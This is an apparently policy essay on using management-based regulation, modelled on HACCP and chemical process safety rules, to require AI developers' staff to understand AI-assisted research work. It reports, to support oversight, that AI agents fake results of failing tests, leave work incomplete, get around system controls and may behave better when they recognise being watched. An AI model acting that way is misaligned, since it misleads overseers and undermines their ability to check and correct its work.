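# Management-based regulation and process indicators as a model for overseeing human comprehension of AI systems

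## What is management-based regulation, and why apply it to human understanding of AI?

Under management-based regulation, the government requires a firm to analyze its own risks, plan how to control them, act on the plan and keep records, but lets the firm choose its methods. More familiar rules dictate a technology or set a result that the firm must reach. US regulators adopted management-based rules for chemical plants in 1992 and for meat and poultry processors in 1996. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes a related proposal for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted work, and if those people could not explain it, the company would have to stop developing that work until they could.

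The proposal responds to a change in who writes the code at these companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged (accepted into the shared codebase) as of May, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share close to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

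The companies do not all count the same thing. Anthropic counts lines of code that reach production and that its tracking can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, and in January 2026 a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70% to 90%. Brockman's figure covers code that models co-authored as well as code they wrote alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of how its researchers use AI, reports effort rather than a share of code. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor.

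Other reported shares of AI-written code are lower, but the figures are older. Fortune reported that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. A study in *Science* examined Python functions from US programmers and found that AI had written about 29% of them. In a survey that EconoTimes described, programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

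The volume of code matters as much to human understanding as the share written by AI. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic rightly warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck.

Some people doing this work say they have lost track of it. One Anthropic employee, whom the company quoted with permission, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that people in his field are "losing the ability and the will" to make the research that models do truly their own. Bodkin and colleagues also quote him as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

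Two remarks are limited evidence, and Anthropic presents its employee's comment as a personal view. OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Both accounts could be true, since a person can choose the direction of research without reading the code that carries it out. The worry does have some broader support from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with researchers from the leading companies, government and academia. In their report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote that researchers already found it hard to understand fully what AI systems produced. They expected automation to leave fewer results that humans can read and less time to read them,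 with competition pushing companies to move fast anyway. They concluded that the less researchers are involved, the harder it becomes for a company to identify, understand and prevent the harms its systems could cause.

### Where a rule can intervene

A government that wanted to address this could write several kinds of rules. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided an organization's work into planning, acting and output, and sorted rules by the stage they target. Their definition of output includes side effects on the public as well as the goods a firm sells.

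Suppose a regulator wants to prevent dirty water in a public swimming pool from making swimmers ill. Prescriptive regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, targets the acting stage. It specifies what the operator must install or do, such as fit a certain type of filter or add a fixed dose of chlorine every morning. Performance-based regulation targets output by setting a limit on the bacteria in a water sample, which the operator can meet by any means.

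Management-based regulation targets the planning stage. A pool operator, for example, has to work out how the water could become unsafe (a crowded weekend, a failed pump), choose its own chlorine limits, decide how often to test the water and what to do when a reading is bad, train the attendants, and write everything down. The inspector asks to see the plan and the logbook.

An inspector can check a filter at a glance and test for bacteria in a laboratory, but checking a plan takes judgment about whether the operator thought hard enough about what could go wrong. Coglianese and Lazer say this ambiguity over what counts as good management is one reason management-based regulation ties public and private bodies together more closely than other regulation does. According to them, regulators typically ask a plan to cover the hazards, the steps to reduce them, procedures for monitoring and correcting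 problems, policies for training employees, and a way to evaluate and refine the plan itself. Some regulators approve plans in advance, and some bring in outside auditors.

A rule that makes a firm publish figures, such as the share of its code that AI writes, is a borderline case of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer count it as an elementary form when its purpose is to change managers' behavior by making them more aware of how their firm affects the public. When its purpose is only to inform the public, they regard disclosure as a goal in itself, which the government could pursue with any type of rule. OpenAI has said that the government should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Full management-based regulation would also require a company to plan and act on the numbers.

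A requirement that staff understand their own AI-assisted work fits the management-based type fairly well. It requires a state of knowledge within the organization and lets the company decide how to achieve it, whether by slower merging, better documentation, smaller teams of agents or something else. It does not prescribe the tools engineers use or cap the harm a model may do. Standard requirements for a plan already include training, so the new parts are mostly testing whether staff understand individual pieces of work and stopping the work when staff fail the test.

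### Process and outcome, leading and lagging

Whoever enforces such a rule has to choose what to measure. A process indicator measures what an organization does or knows. At the pool, it might be the share of attendants who pass a test on water chemistry, or the share of scheduled chlorine checks recorded in the log. An outcome indicator measures the result the public cares about, such as the number of swimmers who fall ill.

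Both process and outcome indicators can be leading or lagging. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator records harm or failure afterwards. Skipped chlorine checks at a swimming pool are a leading process indicator of illness, and a count of sick swimmers is a lagging outcome indicator. A bacteria count that is rising but still below the safe limit is a leading outcome indicator. If an inquiry after an outbreak finds that nobody on shift could read the chlorine meter, that finding is a lagging process indicator.

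The same is true of AI. Behavioral evidence about an AI system consists of test results, monitoring records and incidents, which all concern outcomes, but a test that catches a model sabotaging a task inside the company comes before any harm to the public, whereas an incident report comes after. The same measure can also be leading or lagging depending on which event it is compared with. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat scores on tests of AI research skill as leading indicators, because a model that scores well might soon take over research work. Bodkin and colleagues describe the same scores as lagging proxies for how much AI has already automated.

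A comprehension metric, meaning any number or grade intended to show how well the responsible people understand their work, is a process indicator. It is appealing because it could fall well before anything breaks. But it has the same weakness as the chemistry test for pool attendants, who might all pass while the water stays dirty. Only a comparison with outcomes would show whether the test was worth giving.

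### Three objects of understanding

Comprehension here means that the responsible people can explain, without AI help, what a system or change does, why they made it and how it can fail. But an AI developer's staff could understand or fail to understand several quite different things.

Suppose a team adds a large set of documents to its company's training data for a model, and AI agents do most of the work. Understanding the code and experiments means knowing which documents the filtering script removes, what it does with a damaged file, and what the trial runs measured. Understanding the development process means knowing why the team preferred this data to the alternatives, which runs it discarded, which choices the agents made unprompted, and who accepted the result and why. Understanding the trained model's behavior would mean knowing, for example, why the model flatters users more after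 training on the new documents.

Bodkin and colleagues make much the same distinction in their proposed audits. They would require deep understanding of a contribution's design, its code and the process that led to it, and good familiarity with its findings and the analysis of its results. For the model's internals and the root causes of its behavior, they would require only the level of understanding that prevails in the industry, which is low. A model's behavior emerges from training and is not written into the program by engineers, and nobody can yet reliably work it out from the model's billions of numerical settings.

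Every team would fail without this exemption, so it is hard to fault, but it weakens the comparison with older industries. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Licensing for nuclear plant operators, for instance, certifies people's knowledge of machines whose principles are well understood. An operator who knows the plant can work out what it will do when a valve sticks, whereas an engineer who can explain every line of a training program still cannot deduce what the resulting model will do when a user asks for something dangerous.

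Problems in code can nevertheless make AI development go wrong. Bodkin and colleagues point to AI agents that leave implementations incomplete, fake the results of failing tests or get around system controls, and argue that researchers who do not look closely at an agent's output are less likely to notice. A flaw that passes from the code into a trained model may never be found, and removing it is expensive because the company has to train the model again. Companies also rely on software to catch misbehaving models, and somebody has to know whether that software works.

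### Understanding as one half of oversight

Whether people understand the work matters to a regulator mainly because of what they can then do about it. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research and development accordingly. An actor has oversight to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it so as to produce the outputs it wants, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Understanding is a state and control is an act, and oversight requires both. (Their "process" is the whole of research and development, so it takes in the code and experiments as well as the decisions behind them. It does not take in an explanation of the trained model's behavior.)

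A person can have control without understanding, as when an engineer approves every change without reading it. The reverse is true of a junior colleague who reads every change closely but cannot block one. OpenAI reported that, over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is evidence of control, but as Bodkin and colleagues observe, an intervention rate does not distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

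Chan and colleagues also define the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap because agents produce more work per hour for people to check, while researchers lose hands-on knowledge and companies need fewer of them. It could also narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept, and researchers could use the time agents save them on routine coding to check work. Chan and colleagues do not estimate which effect is larger or say at what level the gap becomes unacceptable.

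### Evidence of understanding, evidence of behavior, or both

AI developers already publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. So far, the conditions that would trigger a pause or extra safeguards have concerned the technology itself, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities or signs that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published regime that requires proof of human understanding as a condition for continuing.

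That could be an accidental omission, or it could reflect a sensible preference for examining the thing that might do the damage. Anthropic's experience with code review gives some reason to doubt how much human understanding protects against. When the company ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its codebase, it estimated that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at building such systems had written that code.

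Selsam argues in the *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models increasingly recognize when people are watching or controlling them, so good behavior in a test is becoming weaker evidence of how they behave outside it. If he is right, a regulator who relies on behavioral tests alone will have worse evidence as models improve. But his argument does not show that requiring human comprehension would work better, because the disposition he fears would lie in the trained model, the one object that Bodkin and colleagues excuse engineers from explaining. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to ask developers for evidence that their people understand the work, evidence of how their systems behave, or both. If it asks for both, it needs to know what each kind of evidence would catch that the other misses.

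## When do regulators require good planning instead of good results?

Regulators of food and chemicals had to choose between checking management and checking results long before anyone proposed questioning AI engineers. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government wants the type of rule that reaches a given goal at the lowest total cost, counting both what firms spend to comply and what the government spends on writing and enforcing the rule. If writing and enforcing rules cost nothing, any type of rule would work equally well, because officials could list exactly the right equipment for every firm or set exactly the right limit. In practice, the choice depends on what officials can find out at a reasonable cost.

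Coglianese and Lazer also assume that firms can usually find cheaper ways to reach a public goal than the government can. The manager of a meat plant knows which machine is hardest to clean. But the manager may have little reason to spend money on a problem that mostly affects strangers, or to tell an inspector about it. Management-based regulation is a way to make the firm use this knowledge.

### The two conditions

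The government's costs depend partly on how hard it is to measure the output that matters or a good proxy for it. Officials can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from a process's inputs, for example, without installing detectors. The costs also depend on how alike the regulated firms are. Coglianese and Lazer count firms in a sector as alike only if most of them operate in similar ways at any one time and their technology stays fairly stable over the years.

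These two conditions combine in four ways. Swimming pools are an easy case, since a laboratory can count the bacteria in a water sample and most pools work in similar ways. Regulators could require a filter or limit bacteria, and either could work. The limit will generally be cheaper, because each operator can look for the least expensive way to comply.

A performance-based rule fits best when the factories discharging waste into a river make different products, such as paper and paint. Officials can measure what comes out of each pipe, but a treatment system that suits the paper mill may be useless or wasteful at the paint factory. Prescriptive regulation might fit better for filling stations with underground fuel tanks. A slow leak can go unnoticed for years, so a limit on leakage is hard to enforce, but the tanks are similar enough that officials could study them once and require the same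 lining and alarm everywhere.

Sectors where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ are the hardest to regulate, because officials cannot enforce a limit they cannot check or name equipment that suits everyone. Coglianese and Lazer find the strongest case for management-based regulation in these sectors. Food processing is one example. A laboratory can detect bacteria in meat, but the results may arrive after the meat has shipped, and contamination varies so much within a single lot that a few samples can miss it. The firms vary too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two juice makers use the same source of ingredients or the same processing technique, or work in identical facilities. Chemical safety is another example. No laboratory test exists for safe handling, and accidents are already rare. The federal workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than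 25,000 facilities, from oil refineries to public wastewater plants.

Coglianese and Lazer also see a place for management-based rules where firms are alike, because better management might sometimes do more good than any available equipment. Regulators can also split a problem into parts and use a different type of rule for each. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), for instance, requires meat plants to plan and also sets limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, however, that if officials cannot measure the results or say what the right equipment is, they may also have trouble telling a good plan from a bad one.

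### Why a firm might prefer not to look

A rule that requires planning is useful only if firms plan in earnest. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages.

At the first stage, the firm decides whether to plan. Planning costs an amount Cp. A firm that does not plan faces an expected penalty P1, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. At the second stage, a firm that has planned knows M, its payoff from carrying out the plan. M counts only the firm's own costs and benefits, so a measure that saves lives but earns the firm nothing has a negative M. The firm can carry out the plan and receive M, or shelve it and face an expected penalty P2. Since the firm does not know M until it has planned, it has to base its first decision on the expected payoff, E(M). The two decisions come down to this:

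- The firm plans if E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1.
- Having planned, it carries out the plan if M is greater than −P2.

Coglianese and Lazer give an example with no penalties. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a process that saves it $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover something that saves nothing or loses money. The expected benefit of planning, E(M), is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. Possible losses do not reduce this figure because the firm can shelve any plan that would lose money. The firm will therefore plan as long as planning costs less than $100,000.

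If the regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, planning still has a 10% chance of saving the firm $1 million. But it also has a 10% chance of uncovering an improvement that benefits only the public, which the regulator will make the firm carry out at a cost of $2 million. E(M) becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, or minus $100,000. The firm stops looking, and the public loses both the improvement the firm would have made voluntarily and the one it would have resisted.

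A large enough penalty for failing to plan can correct this. If planning costs $50,000, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so the expected penalty, P1, must exceed $150,000. A regulator who catches one offender in ten would need a fine of more than $1.5 million.

Depending on the signs of these quantities, Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four scenarios.

| Does planning look worthwhile to the firm in advance? | Does carrying out the plan pay the firm? | What the government must require |
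|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) exceeds Cp | Yes: M is positive | Nothing |
| No: E(M) is below Cp | Yes: M is positive | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) exceeds Cp | No: M is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| No: E(M) is below Cp | No: M is negative | Both |

When a firm benefits from both planning and acting on its plans, a voluntary program may be enough. Many firms have followed the European Union's guidelines for environmental management without being legally required to, although Coglianese and Lazer note that some firms may join such programs only for the publicity.

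The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act is meant for firms that would benefit from acting on a plan but would not otherwise write one. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace how the chemicals move through their facilities, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorized planner certify it. The law does not require them to carry out the plan or make it public. The state environmental agency describes the aim as finding reductions that "make economic sense" for the facilities. Such reductions can go unnoticed because searching for them takes time and money. Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that a manager may expect a search to bring some gain, but too little to justify the effort.

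In a 1997 evaluation of the Massachusetts program, about 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging because the law did not require them to carry out any. But the facilities were reporting on themselves, a single small project was enough to count, and the figure does not show how many projects would have happened anyway.

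Rules are harder to design for firms that expect to gain from planning and then find that carrying out the plan would cost them money. If the government requires only that firms carry out any plans they make, some firms will stop making plans and others will hide what they learned. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the government must at least require firms to be open enough about their planning that it can see what they found.

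They think that, most commonly, neither planning nor following the plan is profitable for a firm. In food safety, their example, investigators can rarely trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant bears little of the cost of its contamination. Food safety rules therefore require firms both to plan and to follow the plan.

In the Massachusetts case, the regulator may only need to check that a firm hired trained people and studied the causes of the hazard. When acting on a plan costs the firm money, the regulator also needs to see the data behind the plan, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the firm follows it. A regulator who can only check that a plan exists will probably get plans that minimize the firm's costs.

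### A developer deciding whether to measure comprehension

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer deciding whether to find out how well its staff understand their AI-assisted work. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a yearly program of oral checks on a sample of projects would cost the developer $2 million, mostly in engineers' time. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the checks will expose a problem worth fixing for the company's own sake, such as a monitoring script that nobody understands and that has stopped working unnoticed. Fixing it would bring a net gain of $15 million. There is a 30% chance that the checks will instead show that a team cannot explain its work on a project that would cost $20 million to suspend. Otherwise they will find nothing important.

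Without a rule, the developer can ignore the team that cannot explain its work. E(M) is 20% of $15 million, or $3 million. This is more than the $2 million cost, so the developer runs the program.

Suppose a rule requires developers to suspend any work their staff cannot explain, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, but lets developers decide whether to check. The expected cost of a suspension is 30% of $20 million, or $6 million. E(M) falls to minus $3 million, and after paying for the checks the developer expects to lose $5 million. It therefore cancels the checks and knows less about its staff's understanding than it would have without the rule.

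The government could require the checks, with an expected penalty of more than $5 million for skipping them. But a developer that writes the questions can make them easy. An easy quiz that costs $200,000 and never finds a problem would save the developer $4.8 million compared with an honest program. The regulator would need a way to recognize an easy quiz and a penalty large enough to outweigh that saving. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the questions, which makes an easy quiz less likely, provided the auditors do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

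The result depends heavily on the cost of a suspension. If a rule covered every leading developer, rivals would sometimes have to stop too, and a suspension might cost $5 million instead of $20 million. The expected loss from an honest program would then be only $500,000, and a modest penalty would be enough.

It also depends on whether the checks find anything worth fixing. Developers benefit from finding some faults, since bugs take down their own products. But if a team's measured understanding had little to do with whether its work fails, the 20% chance would shrink toward zero. The developer would then pay for checks that bring it no benefit, and the public would gain little from them either.

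### The case for managing AI this way

Coglianese has since applied the framework to AI with Colton Crum, a computer scientist. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules to be the main way of controlling it. They compare fixed rules to highway guardrails, which protect drivers without anyone attending to them but can be built only once officials know where the road goes. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but protects other people only while someone holds it. Management-based regulation likewise requires a company to keep watching its systems and responding to what it sees.

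Much of the case for management-based regulation of AI rests on the variety of AI's uses and harms. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, a social media feed can show a teenager material about suicide, and hiring software can favor men. Writing a separate rule for every problem would take a very long time, and a simple rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets. If regulators banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate through zip codes that correlate with race.

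General-purpose models make this harder because one model can have countless uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, examine the alternatives to management-based regulation. Prescriptive rules would require officials to foresee uses that surprise even the developers. Performance-based rules can work for a tool with one well-defined job, but they fail when the job changes. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, which seems harmless, and then let it answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. Rules that require companies to disclose test results give them a reason to score well on the tests without making their systems much safer. Legal liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and a victim may struggle to prove whether the fault lay with the model's developer, its data source, a company that adapted it or the person who used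 it.

Under a management-based rule, the company has to search for the risks itself. Coglianese and Crum would have it document its systems, try to make them fail before release, monitor them afterwards and open its records to auditors. They say staff training would almost certainly be part of any required plan, and compare it to the retraining pilots receive when cockpit technology changes. They also accept some fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to offer crisis hotline information when a user asks how to harm themselves.

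Coglianese and Crum's argument is most persuasive for the many businesses that use AI. It is less clearly right about whether a developer's staff understand their own work. They point out that models also differ in design and training, and that small changes in either can change a model's behavior unpredictably. But most of the variety they describe arises after a model leaves the company that built it, and a comprehension requirement would apply before that.

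Their case also depends on the behavior of AI systems being hard to measure. If tests could measure it cheaply and reliably, Coglianese and Lazer's framework would favor setting limits on behavior and letting developers decide how well their staff need to understand the systems.

### Are the developers too few and too alike?

Even if behavior is hard to measure, a regulator could skip management-based rules and tell the leading developers what to do. The framework recommends prescriptive rules where firms are alike, and there are few leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. An article in Lawfare notes that every major developer except xAI already belongs to one industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It proposes that the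 industry govern itself through binding rules that the government can approve or change, as US securities firms do. Companies that could agree on such rules are presumably alike in many ways.

Prescriptive rules would be easier to enforce. A regulator might require a named engineer to read every change before the company merges it, or limit how many lines of code one person may review in a day. An inspector could check compliance with either rule from the company's records, without judging the quality of the company's plan.

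AI developers may resemble one another, but all of them have changed greatly in the past two years, and Coglianese and Lazer's definition takes change over time into account. At Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code, a 2024 rule requiring people to read every line would now demand eight times as much reading for each engineer's output. The company might do better to have its agents write less code or to concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest parts, but neither would count toward compliance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in regulating advanced AI generally. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date.

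Some prescriptive rules would stay useful longer than others. For example, a regulator could require that at least one named person be able to explain the software a company uses to monitor its models, and that rule would not depend on how much code AI writes. It could combine a few rules like this with a broader management-based rule, much as the USDA combines its bacteria limits with its planning requirements.

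### Trust, capable regulators and willing firms

Other objections apply to management-based regulation in any industry. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied two multi-site Australian mining companies. In one, different mines interpreted and applied the same corporate safety system differently, and trust between workers and managers helped to explain why some had better safety records than others. In the other, a management-based rule imposed from outside could not change behavior at sites where the workplace culture did not support it. Gunningham and Sinclair warn that commitment at head office may not reach the people who do the work, who may comply as a ritual or resist. Enforcing a safety management system depends much more on the company's good faith than enforcing a guardrail height does, because the system is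 open to several interpretations while an inspector can simply measure the guardrail.

The publisher's summary of a later book, *Managing Mining Hazards*, similarly says that audits, reporting and monitoring are fully effective only when backed by trust, commitment and engagement. Even Coglianese warns in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that companies may take their duties seriously at first but later let them decline into rote paperwork.

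This could plausibly happen at an AI developer. If a failed comprehension check stops a project, the team and its manager share an interest in passing, and the quickest way to pass may be to rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote. It could happen even without a remote site, since Gunningham and Sinclair note that subcultures also form around professions and ranks. A company's safety staff might value the checks while its researchers treat them as a nuisance.

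An oral examination may require less trust than a written plan. If an outside examiner asks an engineer what happens when a script encounters a damaged file, the answer will be right or wrong. Deciding which questions matter still takes judgment, so an examination is only partly comparable to measuring a guardrail. Gunningham and Sinclair also cite evidence that mandatory management-based rules have clearer and stronger effects than voluntary ones, which suggests that compulsion can have some effect even where commitment is lacking. They add, however, that there is little evidence of any kind.

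Regulators also have to be able to judge what they see. The USDA keeps inspectors in every meat plant it oversees, but a 2002 government review found that they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take them up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas, but a plan for AI-assisted research might be obsolete within months. Anyone examining AI engineers would need to know enough to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right, and developers probably want to hire the people who know that much.

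The small number of AI developers helps, because an agency can study a handful of companies far more closely than it could study thousands of plants. Coglianese and Crum say that regulating general-purpose AI will take more money and talent than most other regulation. A small agency with a few very good examiners seems more achievable than an inspectorate the size of the USDA's.

But examiners who deal with the same few companies every year may become too close to them. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Regulation and the role of trust* (2009) describes how, after a mining disaster, political pressure led the New South Wales mines inspectorate to replace its habit of advising and persuading with a much tougher approach. Their fieldwork suggests that the old approach can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and that the tougher one can be equally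 counterproductive. Private auditors could share the work, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that auditors have some reason to be lenient with the clients who pay them.

The last objection is that the rule works only if firms want it to. Coglianese and Nash report that at a Harvard conference on management-based strategies in environmental protection, several participants said firms change their behavior only if their attitudes change or their incentives are strong enough. They doubted that these strategies could achieve either. Many thought the largest improvements require major investments, which planning alone would not bring about. Firms that merely go through the motions can even earn rewards that better firms miss because they lack the paperwork. Similarly, a well-coached team could pass a comprehension check, while a team that understood its work but explained it badly might fail.

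Recent experience with AI developers partly supports this objection. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants an enforceable federal law based on rules.

However, its evidence is stronger against voluntary commitments than against management-based regulation. The developers wrote their safety frameworks themselves, and the group says that no external standard prevented them from retreating from their commitments. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, P1 and P2 were close to zero, and the model predicts that a firm in that position will drop a commitment once it becomes expensive. Several participants at the Harvard conference likewise believed that management-based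 strategies work only, or best, when firms face a credible threat of regulation.

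## How do food and chemical safety rules make firms prove planning and competence?

If firms plan seriously only when someone can penalize them for pretending, a management-based rule has to produce evidence that an outsider can check. Two US systems have done this for decades. The first is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a planning system that the FDA has required of seafood processors since 1997 and of juice processors since 2002. The USDA phased it in at meat and poultry plants between 1998 and 2000. The second is process safety management (PSM), a 1992 Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that protects workers at plants that handle dangerous chemicals. PSM also requires employers to check that the people who run a process understood their training.

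### A HACCP plan for apple juice

An apple juice company must start with a written hazard analysis under the federal juice rule (eCFR, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, as of July 2026). The company lists what could make its juice dangerous and decides which hazards are reasonably likely, meaning that a prudent processor would control them. FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004) gives an example in which a company considers germs on the apples, patulin (a poison that mold produces), metal from the grinder's blades, and pesticides. The company must control the first three, but it drops pesticides because unapproved residues are uncommon in US produce and typically have no severe effect on health.

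Next, the company identifies its critical control points, the steps at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. These often differ from the steps where the hazards arise. A screen further down the line catches metal from the grinder, and the pasteurizer kills germs that arrive on the apples. Heat does not destroy patulin, so the company controls it earlier by rejecting any shipment that lacks the supplier's guarantee of no fallen fruit and by having workers pick rotten apples off the belt.

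Each control point needs a critical limit, a value the company must meet. For germs, the juice rule requires a treatment that cuts the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice by a factor of at least 100,000, called a 5-log reduction. Such a treatment also controls the weaker microbes. Three seconds at 160°F is enough for *E. coli* O157:H7, *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, but the parasite *Cryptosporidium* may survive heat better, so the FDA recommends six seconds for apple juice. A company can instead heat the juice to 180°F for 0.3 seconds, or use another technology, such as ultraviolet light, if it can show the same reduction.

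The rule sets the size of the reduction, so the number of microbes left depends on how many the juice contained before treatment. The FDA expects untreated juice to contain only about 10 to 100 of the relevant microbes per gram. The table shows the effect of a 5-log reduction on a 250-gram glass of juice.

| Microbes per gram before treatment | Microbes in the glass before treatment | Average number in the glass after treatment |
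|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 million | 250 |
| 100 | 25,000 | 0.25 (one for every four glasses) |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.025 (one for every 40 glasses) |

The FDA considers the risk from ordinary juice tolerable after this treatment. A badly contaminated batch could meet the same limit and still have hundreds of microbes in each glass, so the limit protects people only if the FDA is right about how contaminated the untreated juice is.

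In the FDA's example, a recorder tracks the temperature continuously, and the operator of the pasteurizer checks it every hour. Once a day the operator also checks the pump setting, which determines how long the juice stays hot. The rule requires the log to contain the actual values, not just "OK", entered when someone observes them, with the date, the time and that person's signature or initials.

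Suppose the operator finds at 11 a.m. that the temperature fell below the critical limit, to 157°F, at 10:20. In the example plan, the operator adjusts the pasteurizer and the company sets aside the juice that went through after 10:20. The company can reheat that juice, destroy it or divert it to a nonfood use. It also has to correct the cause and document what it did. A company with no plan for that failure must hold the juice until a qualified person has reviewed whether it is fit to sell. Someone with HACCP training must then decide whether the company's plan needs to change.

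The company also has to verify that the system works. In the example, someone compares the temperature recorder with a mercury thermometer every day and calibrates that thermometer once a year. A person with HACCP training reviews and signs the monitoring records within a week. At least once a year, and whenever a change could affect the hazards, a trained person has to reconsider whether the plan would control the hazards if everyone followed it. Under the rule, such changes include new software in the processing system.

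Under the rule, juice is adulterated if the company fails to have and follow such a system, even if nobody finds a germ in it. In August 2010, the FDA enforced the limit by sending a warning letter to Juice Pac, a company in Bowling Green, Kentucky, saying that it had to achieve the 5-log reduction (Flynn, 2010, *Juice Maker Must Reduce Microorganism Count*).

Among juice companies, only citrus processors that sanitize the peel instead of treating the juice itself have to test the finished product. They must test a 20-milliliter sample from every 1,000 gallons, or about one part in 190,000, for a common type of *E. coli*. If two of seven consecutive samples test positive, the company must treat its controls as inadequate and immediately switch to a process that kills germs in the juice after extraction. The FDA estimates that properly treated juice has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing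 this way. In effect, the agency requires product tests where evidence about the process is weakest.

### Does writing a plan teach a firm about its process?

The FDA considered several alternatives to HACCP for juice, including more inspections and mandatory pasteurization. When it issued the HACCP rule in 2001, it argued that inspectors cannot put safety into food and that processors have to design it into their systems. It saw records as a better guide than inspections alone. An inspection shows how a firm is doing on one day, whereas several weeks of records might reveal a pasteurizing temperature slowly drifting down.

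It also argued that writing a plan gives juice processors a working knowledge of their system and of where contamination could enter it. This is plausible, but the rule doesn't require the plan's writer to work for the company, only to have completed a suitable HACCP course or have equivalent job experience. A juice maker can therefore hire a consultant to write its plan and learn very little from it.

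The same requirement applies to anyone who verifies or modifies the plan or reviews the records, but not to the operator who watches the temperature. This seems reasonable for juice, because the operator can see from a dial whether the treatment is working. Running a chemical plant can require much more judgment.

### What a chemical plant has to write down

PSM covers plants that hold at least a set amount of a listed substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Before analyzing the hazards, the employer must compile written information on the chemicals, the equipment and the technology, according to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, as in force in August 2026. This includes the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures and pressures, and what would happen if the process went outside them.

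A team then carries out the hazard analysis. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations, and must include at least one employee with experience of that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. It can choose among several established methods, such as asking how each part could fail or working backward from an accident to its possible causes. The analysis has to cover human factors, the consequences if safety controls fail, and any previous incident that could have become a catastrophe. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and document how. A team has to update the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep every version for the life of the process. After an accident, an investigator can therefore see which hazards the employer knew about and what it did about them.

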